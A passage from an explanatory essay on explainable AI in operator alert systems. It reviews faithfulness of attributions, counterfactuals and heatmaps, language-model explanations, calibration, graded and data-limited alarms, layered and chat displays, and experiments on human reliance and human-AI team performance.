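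Other versions avoid this by filling in each missing reading independently of the others. A sensor the model ignores then correctly gets zero. But the software has to run the model on cases where one sensor shows a bearing shaking violently and its twin shows the same bearing motionless. No such case occurred in the training data, so the model's output may be meaningless.

An explanation that credits an input the model doesn't use can have serious consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, which such tools do use, so an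 approximation can closely match a tool's predictions while using different inputs.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes how the model produced its score, not what is happening in the machine. The bearing's wear causes both the vibration and the heat. Blowing cold air over the casing would lower the temperature reading, and therefore the score, without stopping the wear.

Some inputs affect a model's output but have no connection to the fault. Afroogh and colleagues call these suppressor variables. The casing temperature, for instance, depends on both the bearing and the weather, so a good model might subtract the outside temperature. A casing at 70 °C is far more worrying on a 5 °C morning than on a 35 °C afternoon. The attribution could then list "outside temperature" as a main reason for the alert. That would describe the calculation correctly, but an operator could easily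 conclude that cold weather damages bearings.

### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the readings that would have prevented the alert. The software searches for readings *x*′ as close as possible to today's readings *x* for which the score falls below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, returning vibration to its usual level would prevent the alert because the score would drop to 0.20. Returning temperature to its usual level would leave the score at 0.35, which is still above the threshold. The operator therefore reads "no alert if vibration were at its usual level".

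Anyone can verify that sentence by running the model again with the changed reading, a more direct check than most post hoc explanations allow. But the explanation is incomplete. If the plant raised the threshold to 0.40, a normal value for either reading would prevent the alert, and the software would have to choose which one to mention. The search may also return a combination of readings that the machine can never produce. And an operator in a hurry could mistake the sentence for advice on how to clear the alert.

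What counts as "as close as possible" also depends on how different units are compared. Somebody has to decide how many degrees count as much as one millimetre per second, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

The same decision affects explanations by similar past cases. The software stores earlier windows of readings with their outcomes, measures how far each is from the current readings and shows the nearest ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that doctors and lawyers already check their decisions against past cases. The list is faithful if the model makes its prediction by averaging the outcomes of those same cases. But if a neural network made the prediction and another program looked up the cases afterwards, those cases may not have influenced the prediction.

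Rare faults are the hardest to match to past cases. If the records contain only three clogged filters, the five closest matches to a fourth must include at least two cases of something else.

### Heatmaps on images

When the input is a picture, the software explains its result by colouring the image rather than listing inputs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. One common method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change a label's score, and marks the pixels with the largest effect.

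A heatmap shows the operator which parts of the image affect the model's output, but not how the model uses them. In Rudin's example, a network's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog. Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct label, so viewers don't notice the problem. If a heatmap highlights the bearing in a thermal image of the compressor, the model may be responding to a hot bearing, a cracked housing or sharp edges.

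Afroogh and colleagues describe a more damaging test by Adebayo's team, who replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. An explanation of what the network had learned should have changed beyond recognition, but some methods, particularly Guided Backpropagation, still produced similar-looking maps. Even a good map may add little for an expert. For example, a radiologist deciding whether to biopsy a lesion in a mammogram gets a map that highlights the lesion she has already found.

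### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn all this into a sentence, which operators will probably find easier to read than a bar chart. The model receives the readings, perhaps with another program's score and attributions, and writes a likely continuation piece by piece. This process does not guarantee that the text describes the calculation behind the alert.

If a separate detector raised the alert, the text can be no more faithful than the attributions it is based on, and it may add claims that are not in them. "Bearing wear", for example, appears in neither of the compressor's two readings. If the language model itself judged that there was a fault, its written reason is a separate output that may not reflect how it reached that judgment. Afroogh and colleagues cite a finding by Turpin's team that the step-by-step reasoning language models write often fails to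 capture how they reached their answers.

Developers can test whether the model's written reason is faithful by planting a clue. They give the model the compressor readings and an irrelevant remark, such as a note that the last shift suspected the filter. If the diagnosis switches from bearing to filter while the written reason mentions only temperature and vibration, the reason is unfaithful.

The critique also cites a study of news verification in which 25% of the explanations that GPT-4 wrote gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. That figure measures whether the reasons were true, not whether they were the ones the model used. A model can reach the right answer through false reasoning and report that reasoning faithfully. False reasons are a problem for an operator even when they are faithful. In a neuroradiology study, GPT-4 sometimes recommended non-standard scanning protocols on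 nonsensical grounds and rarely expressed doubt. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they also write better, so the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

### Right advice with a wrong reason

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a wrong reason does harm even when the advice is right. The participants were 160 people in the United States, recruited online without regard to background. They classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a short pre-test, each person classified twelve buildings in one of four conditions: without help, with the AI's answer, with the answer and a correct explanation, or with the answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers made sure its answers were always right. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but didn't fit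 the style the AI had named.

Everyone then classified six more buildings alone and described each style in their own words. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two human coders.

| Group (40 people each) | Correct in the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
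| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers. They also scored below the other two groups, but those differences could be due to chance. In the main task, they did significantly worse only than the group with correct explanations. The AI was always right, so every mistake in the three groups with AI came from someone rejecting correct advice.

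The results do not support the abstract's further claim that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone. People given wrong explanations scored 63.3% afterwards, against 65.4% for those who had seen only answers and 72.5% for those given correct explanations, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Spitzer and colleagues themselves report that their hypothesis on this point was not supported. The study still supports a narrower but worrying finding that people given wrong explanations ended up with a poorer understanding than people given none.

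The participants were beginners who spent about 15 minutes on the study. An experienced plant operator already knows how bearings fail and is unlikely to unlearn it from a few bad alerts. A trainee who learns much of the job from the alert screen is more like the participants.

### The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of attaching explanations to models that they can't. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace that model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Afroogh and colleagues add that such explanations tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary. For an operator, these cases are the alerts that only just crossed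 the threshold, where she most needs help.

An opaque model also makes it hard to use outside knowledge. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission. Similarly, an operator who knows that a maintenance crew has just worked on the compressor has to guess whether an opaque model's score already reflects that work.

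Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, calling it a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, from records that included trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. She also reports that a model with three short rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more inputs.

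Recent benchmarks partly support her. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate by only a limited margin. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, shows a clearer gap. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, and the best version of the EBM scored 1,292 against 1,569 for the leading neural network. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss, so the EBM would lose to that network in about five comparisons out of six.

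However, Elo counts wins without measuring their size. TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's on each dataset. This gap averages 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for the leading neural network, which has a gap too because no single method is best on every dataset. The EBM's gap has probably grown since then. *TabAbax* (2026) shows a later leaderboard on the same benchmark, where large pre-trained models lead with scores of up to 1,957.

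A faithful reason can easily be worth more than a 14% reduction in error if it helps the operator choose what to check. As a rough illustration, suppose a more accurate model removed 14.4% of the full compressor model's 1,998 false alerts and still caught the same faults. The share of real alerts would rise from 4.5% to 5.3%, whereas a positive check on the right bearing raised it to 49%. The more accurate model could still be the better choice where there is nothing to check, or where it catches faults that the readable one misses.

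A plant that wants an interpretable model will have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. For sorting cases into two classes, such as fault and no fault, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

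Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and raw signals. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 samples a second produces 600,000 numbers a minute, and a rule about any single one of them would be meaningless. Engineers can first calculate named quantities, such as the energy at the frequency where a damaged bearing rattles, and give those to a readable model, but they lose whatever information those quantities leave out. A neural network can extract the quantities instead, but then the operator can read the last step of the calculation and not the first. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

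Post hoc explanations are also useful for auditing, and her argument mostly doesn't undermine that use. A developer who examines ten thousand attributions can tolerate a thousand bad ones because she is looking for patterns. If antibiotic orders are often among the main reasons given for sepsis alerts, she can retrain the model without them and compare the results. The nurse has only one explanation for one patient, so she can't average out its errors.

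### Faithful to the model, true of the machine

Afroogh and colleagues go further than Rudin and argue that explaining opaque models to their users is incoherent. In their view, deep explanations are faithful but too complicated to follow, and simplifying them makes them unfaithful. They also argue that if a second model explains the first completely, the first is no longer opaque and needs no separate explanation. If the second model's explanation is incomplete, a third model must explain how the two are related, and so on without end.

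The logical argument seems weaker than the evidence around it. A developer can find out where an explanation fails without a third model, by changing an input and watching the score. An incomplete explanation can also be good enough for its purpose. The compressor operator doesn't need every step of the calculation to know where to send the technician.

Others share their doubts about the methods themselves, including people who are trying to improve them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, the page for a project funded by the US Air Force and MIT, says that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

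Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations with certification, in which qualified experts test how well an AI system performs. They compare this with acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification would help a plant decide which model to buy, but it measures average performance, so an operator can't use it to decide which of today's alerts to reject.

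An example from neuroradiology shows how difficult it is to test an explanation. Researchers used BERT, a language model, to choose scanning protocols, and made heatmaps of the words that influenced its choices. When they deleted the highlighted words, the model's performance fell sharply, so it did depend on them. Yet experts found that the heatmaps often missed the clinically decisive terms and emphasised generic ones. The deletion test could not show whether the model was relying on the wrong words or the heatmaps showed only some of the words it used.

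The compressor operator is in a similar position when the technician comes back. If he finds a worn bearing, she knows that the alert was real, but not that the model relied on the vibration reading. Its score may have depended on the outside temperature and been right by chance. To find out, the developers have to change only the vibration reading and see whether the score changes. She can't do this while handling an alert at 05:40, but they can do it for thousands of stored alerts before the system goes live.

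## What the alert should show, and how much

Developers can show that a reason is faithful and still display it in a form that operators have no time to use. The operator has perhaps twenty seconds for a first look. In that time she needs to see how likely the problem is and whether the data behind the estimate are sound, with the supporting evidence easy to open if she wants it.

### Making 70% mean 70%

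A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70 of every 100 alerts marked 70% turn out to be real. Developers check this by grouping past alerts by stated probability and counting the real ones in each group. A grid company testing overload alerts, for example, has to collect them while the model runs without showing them to operators, because an operator who acts on an alert may prevent the overload and make a good prediction look like a false alarm.

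| Stated probability | Alerts | Real overloads | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 30% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 50% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |

This invented model is overconfident throughout. Its probabilities add up to 312 expected overloads, but only 202 occurred. An operator who takes "90%" literally expects one in ten of those alerts to be false, but the actual rate is one in four.

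The usual repair corrects the model's output without changing the model. Software fits a curve through a table like this one and displays the observed frequency instead of the stated one, so an alert that used to read 70% now reads 50%. This makes the percentages more accurate but keeps the alerts in the same order, so the model is no better at telling real overloads from false ones. A model that marked every one of these alerts 20% would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an operator choose between them.

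The correction is also limited by the records it is based on. The last row has only 80 alerts, so the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 85%. A plant with rare faults may need years to collect enough alerts for a row. If the company connects a large wind farm, it has to count again, much as hospitals had to find their own cutoffs for the sepsis score.

### Graded alarms

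With an on/off alarm, all 1,000 of those messages look the same. If the operator has time to investigate only 300 and has no other information to choose them by, she will find about 61 of the 202 real overloads.

A graded alarm uses several levels to show how likely the problem is. Suppose alerts with a stated probability of 50% or more are red and the rest are amber. Of the 300 red alerts, 152 are real. An operator who investigates the red alerts finds two and a half times as many overloads as before, with the same model and the same amount of work.

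The other 50 real overloads are among the 700 amber alerts, so only 7% of amber alerts are real. If she learns to ignore amber, she will miss a quarter of all the overloads. Alarm rules in the process industries require a defined response for every alarm. Under such a rule, amber might mean "check before the deadline" and red "choose an action now". If two colours require the same response, the designer can merge them.

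### Showing what the score means for the decision

An operator shown a calibrated probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Many people would probably dismiss an alert marked 40% as "less likely than not", even when a missed problem would be so much worse than a false alarm that acting is justified.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose a display that accounts for both the probability of an attack and the consequences of a wrong decision. It is for analysts in security operations centres, who decide whether to escalate an alert for investigation or close it. The paper assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which by the usual rule gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. The analyst would see a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based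 on that threshold.

They compared three escalation rules on a public set of network traffic records, using two ordinary detection models. The first rule escalates at 50% and represents a screen that shows only the model's verdict. The second escalates at 70% and represents analysts who see an uncalibrated score and escalate only when it looks high. The third uses the 9% threshold and represents the proposed display.

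| Model | Escalate from | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

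Compared with the 50% rule, the cost falls by a factor of about 6 for one model and 15 for the other, though the abstract describes the saving as "orders of magnitude".

However, this result is more about thresholds than displays. No analysts took part, and the simulation assumes that each screen leads people to always apply a particular threshold. The improvement therefore comes largely from replacing a 50% threshold with a 9% one when a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-person study that would test the display itself, but leave it for future work.

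The uncertainty label makes no difference in their simulation. Alerts between 45% and 55% are labelled highly uncertain and escalated even if they fall below the threshold, but with a threshold of 9%, they would all be escalated anyway.

The number of false alarms also rises by half or more. That trade-off is worthwhile in data with at least 32,490 attacks, but a live centre sees far fewer attacks among its alerts, and its analysts would spend most of the extra time on harmless traffic. A modest but useful change is to show "act above 10%" next to "20%", so the operator doesn't have to calculate the threshold.

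### When the data are late or missing

Even a well-calibrated probability can be unreliable when the inputs are worse than those in the records used to calibrate it, as they often are in port traffic centres. Operators there watch ships by radar and by AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. *LEAS* (2025), a paper on an AI-based demonstrator for such centres, includes "be accurate and in real time" in its list of requirements for a decision-support tool.

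If a ship travelling at 15 knots last reported its position three minutes ago, it may have moved three-quarters of a nautical mile since then. A model that predicts how closely two ships will pass can extrapolate from the old position, but its warning that they will pass within 0.2 miles looks just as precise as one based on fresh data. If two ships use the same identification number, software that joins their reports into one track shows a single ship jumping back and forth.

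Crews make the same mistake without any AI. In an account published by the marine insurer Gard, a former seafarer and casualty investigator recalls many accidents in which bridge teams relied mainly on AIS to avoid collisions and neglected to look at the radar or out of the window. Radar measures the other ship's movement directly, so it gives the operator an independent second reading, as a hand-held instrument does for the compressor technician.

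One remedy is to limit how strong an alert can be when the data are poor. Miller and Durlik proposed a port-traffic system in 2026 that does this when ship-position data are late or missing. Their evidence comes from simulation, so it can't show how operators in a working port would respond.

In its simplest form, the software calculates one alert level from the risk and another from the state of the data, and displays the lower of the two. An invented set of limits might look like this:

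| Data on the two ships | Strongest alert allowed | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Positions under 30 seconds old, radar agrees | Red | Warns both ships now |
| A position over two minutes old, or radar disagrees | Amber | Checks radar, calls the ship |
| No position for five minutes | Notice of lost data | Finds the ship by radar or radio |

By keeping red alerts rare and believable, the limit protects against the cry-wolf effect.

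A serious objection is that missing data and danger can have the same cause. A ship that loses electrical power may stop transmitting and steering at the same moment, and someone who jams position signals over a harbour affects every ship in it. A system that went quiet in those conditions would be quiet when the port most needed it. The last row of the table therefore has to produce its own message, with a response attached, because an operator will otherwise assume that silence means all is well.

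It also seems better to limit the alert's recommended action than its urgency. If a position is three minutes old, the operator has less reason to order a course change but more reason to check the radar at once. The screen should state that a limit applies and why, for example "amber: position 3 minutes old". Otherwise the operator may read amber as low risk, when it means the risk is hard to judge.

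Developers can measure how much missing data affects calibration by making separate calibration tables for alerts with complete data and alerts with gaps. If alerts marked 70% are real 70% of the time with complete data but 40% of the time with gaps, the display should show different numbers in the two cases.

### What, why and what next

Much of the research on how to display a system's reasoning starts from situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) gives the standard definition of this term, which is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen in the near future.

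The situation awareness-based agent transparency model applies those parts to the machine. It sets out three levels of information that a system can show about itself:

| Level | Question | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Forecasting flow on line 14, which may overload |
| 2 | Why? | Wind output is high and a parallel line is out of service |
| 3 | What does it expect next? | Flow passes the limit at 14:40, with a 20% probability |

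Most explanation methods, including feature attribution, supply only the middle row. A list of the readings that raised the score does not show when the overload will occur or what will happen if the operator waits, and she needs to know both to decide when to act.

The levels are kinds of information, and an alert needn't show them in order. If all of level 1 comes before any of level 3, the operator could easily have to read through a description of the model to find the deadline. The levels also don't specify how much of each kind to show. More information can help the operator spot a bad alert, but it takes time to read, and during an alarm flood she is reading several alerts at once.

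Designers usually layer the display. The operator first sees one line, and can open the evidence if she has the time and a reason to. But she may not open it, so any fact that could reverse her decision, such as the forecast being out of date, belongs on the first line, even if that makes the line longer. A full list of thirty attributions can go behind a click.

How much the alert should show also depends on how long the operator has to decide. An operator with 25 minutes loses little if she takes one minute to read the evidence. If she has 40 seconds, she will read only the first line, so it must contain enough for her to decide.

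In a review of 100 studies on autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains, how much and when, to avoid overloading her. The idea is attractive, but it would probably be safer to change the amount of detail while keeping every item in its usual place, because a display that rearranges itself would give the operator an unfamiliar screen in an emergency.

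### Layers tested on security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared a layered display with simpler ones. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each of four styles, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave two or three sentences of reasoning. A third gave counterfactuals, for example that the alert would have lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals had sliders that let people try other values. The layered style showed the confidence bar first, then structured reasoning if the participant asked for it.

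| | Confidence only | Written reasons | Counterfactuals | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People were more accurate with the layered display than with a confidence bar or written reasons alone, and they took less than a second longer than with the confidence bar. The layered display's lead over counterfactuals could be due to chance, but people found counterfactuals much harder work. Counterfactuals also took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which adds up to half an hour over 400 alerts.

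Written reasons were the quickest to read, but newcomers sometimes accepted them uncritically. Oddly, the paper still recommends them as the main style for junior analysts. Its advice to keep the probability, the reason and the "what if" visibly separate is better supported, since participants reported confusion when a display mixed them.

The study has no group without explanations, so it can rank the four styles but can't show that any of them beats a plain alert. It also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong. The trust score, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. It measures how much people trusted the system, not whether that trust was warranted. The percentages are rough because the study had only 24 people and four alerts per style. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting guidelines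 as preliminary.

### Asking the system questions

A chat window takes layering further, because the operator sees only the evidence she asks for. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this on alerts about cyberattacks on drones. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups. The first group saw only the detector's verdict. The second had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals, charts of how each input affects the score, and a tool for trying other values. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence in ordinary English.

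Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event, giving a judgment before and after using the interface. The detector was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers made its confidence uninformative by mixing high-confidence mistakes with low-confidence correct answers, so that people had to look at the evidence.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
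| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgment when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but someone who accepted all the detector's verdicts would have been right 70% of the time. The chat group did about as well, and the dashboard group only a little better. The gain over the first group seems to come mostly from people agreeing with the detector more often.

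The bottom row shows the downside of that agreement. When people had judged an alert correctly and the detector had not, those with the chat window nearly always gave up their own answer. They didn't notice anything wrong. They rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the system about equally (4.23 against 4.20).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to notice. This is plausible and fits what Rajhans saw among newcomers. But Nguyen and colleagues report statistical tests only across all three groups, not between the dashboard and chat groups. With 19 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could well be due to chance. The evidence that explanations made people abandon correct judgments is stronger than the evidence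 that chat is worse than a dashboard.

The participants were not drone operators, and they were auditing past incidents. The experiment also removed the cue that a well-designed alert would provide, because its confidence figures were not calibrated. Calibrated figures might have helped people pick out some of the six wrong verdicts, whichever interface they used.

### One alert, redesigned

The grid alert from the windy afternoon shows how the parts fit together. At 14:00, the operator's screen reads:

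> LINE 14: OVERLOAD RISK HIGH

She can't tell from this how likely the overload is, when it would happen or what the word "high" is based on.

The model's raw score is 0.35. According to the calibration table, alerts marked 30% are real 15% of the time and those marked 50% are real 35% of the time, so a score of 35% corresponds to a probability of about 20%. That is still above the company's threshold of 10%. The wind forecast behind the score is three hours old, which limits the alert to amber, and a new one is due at 14:15. As before, she has until 14:25 to move generation. The new first line reads:

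> AMBER. Line 14: 20% chance of overload by 14:40 (act above 10%). Wind forecast 3 hours old, next at 14:15. Decide by 14:25.

The rest opens on request, always in the same place:

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Why | Wind output in the north is high, and line 15, which runs parallel, is out of service |
| What to check | Live output of the northern wind farms against the forecast |
| What next | Expected flow every five minutes until 15:00, with and without moving generation |
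| What is left out | Repairs in progress and planned switching |
| Record | All inputs, the raw score, the model version and the calibration table |

The operator can see from the first line alone that she loses nothing by waiting for the new forecast. If the forecast lowers the probability to 4%, the message clears and the log keeps the reason. If it raises the probability to 60%, the alert turns red and she has ten minutes left to order the move. If the forecast doesn't arrive, the 20% still stands, so she should move generation at 14:25 based on the old figures. The amber alert limits what the system recommends at 14:00, but she still has to decide what to do.

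If she opens the evidence, the most useful entry may be the one on what the model leaves out. She knows that a crew expects to have line 15 back in service at 14:20, and she can see from the entry that the 20% doesn't account for the repair. Calling the crew may resolve the question sooner than waiting for the forecast.

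## Whether explanations improve decisions

The redesigned grid alert gives the operator more information than "overload risk high" did, but she could read all of it, like it and still make the same mistakes. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving some people only the AI's answer and others the answer with an explanation, then comparing the two groups' decisions. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they measure.

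### Counting the decisions that changed

The most informative experiments record each person's judgment twice, before and after the AI's advice. The cases where the person and the AI disagree at first show how well she uses the advice, and two measures cover them:

relative AI reliance = cases she corrected ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her answer ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

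Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each. Suppose an operator judges 100 alerts as real or false, sees the AI's verdict on each, and decides again:

| Her first judgment | AI's verdict | Alerts | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 0.45, so she is fairly good at taking correct advice but poor at resisting wrong advice.

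Alone, she would have been right 50 times. With the AI she was right 67 times, so the advice helped her, but the AI alone would have been right 70 times. The pair therefore fell short of complementary performance, which requires human and AI together to do better than either alone. To beat the AI, she had to correct more of its mistakes than she introduced, but she corrected 9 by keeping her own answer and introduced 12 by rejecting correct advice. If she had kept 13 of the 20 correct judgments she made where the AI was wrong, the pair would have been right 71 times.

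Many studies report only how often people agree with the AI, which can hide all of this. Two colleagues who start from the same first judgments could have exactly the same agreement rate as she does:

| | Colleague A | The operator | Colleague B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, out of 40 | 20 | 28 | 38 |
| Kept, out of 20 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Agreement with the AI | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Correct in the end | 51% | 67% | 87% |

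A trust questionnaire can't distinguish the three either, since they might all rate the system four out of five. In the drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people trusted the chat window and the dashboard about equally, but their relative self-reliance was lower with the chat window.

The measures also have weaknesses. They need cases where the AI is wrong, and some experiments have none. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice, so none of them could overrely on it. The counts are often small. If the operator was self-reliant in 9 of 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Asking for a first judgment may also make people more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift.

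A deeper objection is that both measures grade a decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. In its example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this standard, a bank clerk who accepts the advice both times has relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which assesses whether the person followed her own judgment or the AI's advice according to which was more likely to be right, given what she knew.

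If we grade the compressor operator by outcome, she underrelied on the system each time a negative check led her to dismiss a real fault, even though her strategy was sound. Grading by outcome is good enough in an experiment with many cases and known answers, where luck mostly averages out, but it is a poor way to judge one operator after one accident.

Relying on an AI appropriately doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting pictures with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both people accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Blake is still wrong nearly half the time, even though both rely on the AI almost perfectly.

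### Early experiments

Much of the early work looked encouraging because people given AI advice and explanations did better than people working alone. But in many of these experiments the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so they would have improved even if the explanations had only persuaded them to follow the AI blindly.

In a 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but showing them an explanation as well as the AI's answer and confidence made little difference to how well they did. The explanations mostly made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

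Fok and Weld list 29 results of this kind, on tasks from predicting apartment prices to choosing treatment for sepsis. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance, meaning they did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In three, including the two from Bansal's team, they did, but people shown only the AI's answer and confidence also did so. The other five were successes for explanations, and involved mazes, trivia and other questions with a definite answer.

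*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of experiments, giving larger ones more weight than a tally would. It measured effects in standard deviations so that experiments with different scores could be compared. People with AI advice and explanations performed 0.59 standard deviations better than unaided people, across 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so the benefit seems to have come almost entirely from the advice itself.

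The evidence on explanations was thin, with 11 comparisons and 999 observations, and the results varied. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. An average near zero is therefore compatible with some explanations making decisions much better and others making them much worse.

### Worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review so far. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well the human and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

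They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better than what it was compared with.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
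| The better of the two, where that was the human | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for tasks where people chose between fixed options, which is closest to what an operator does with an alert.

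The last two rows suggest that people add most when they are already good at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screens and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own accuracy. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

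Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on both and more on dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they analysed had tried this.

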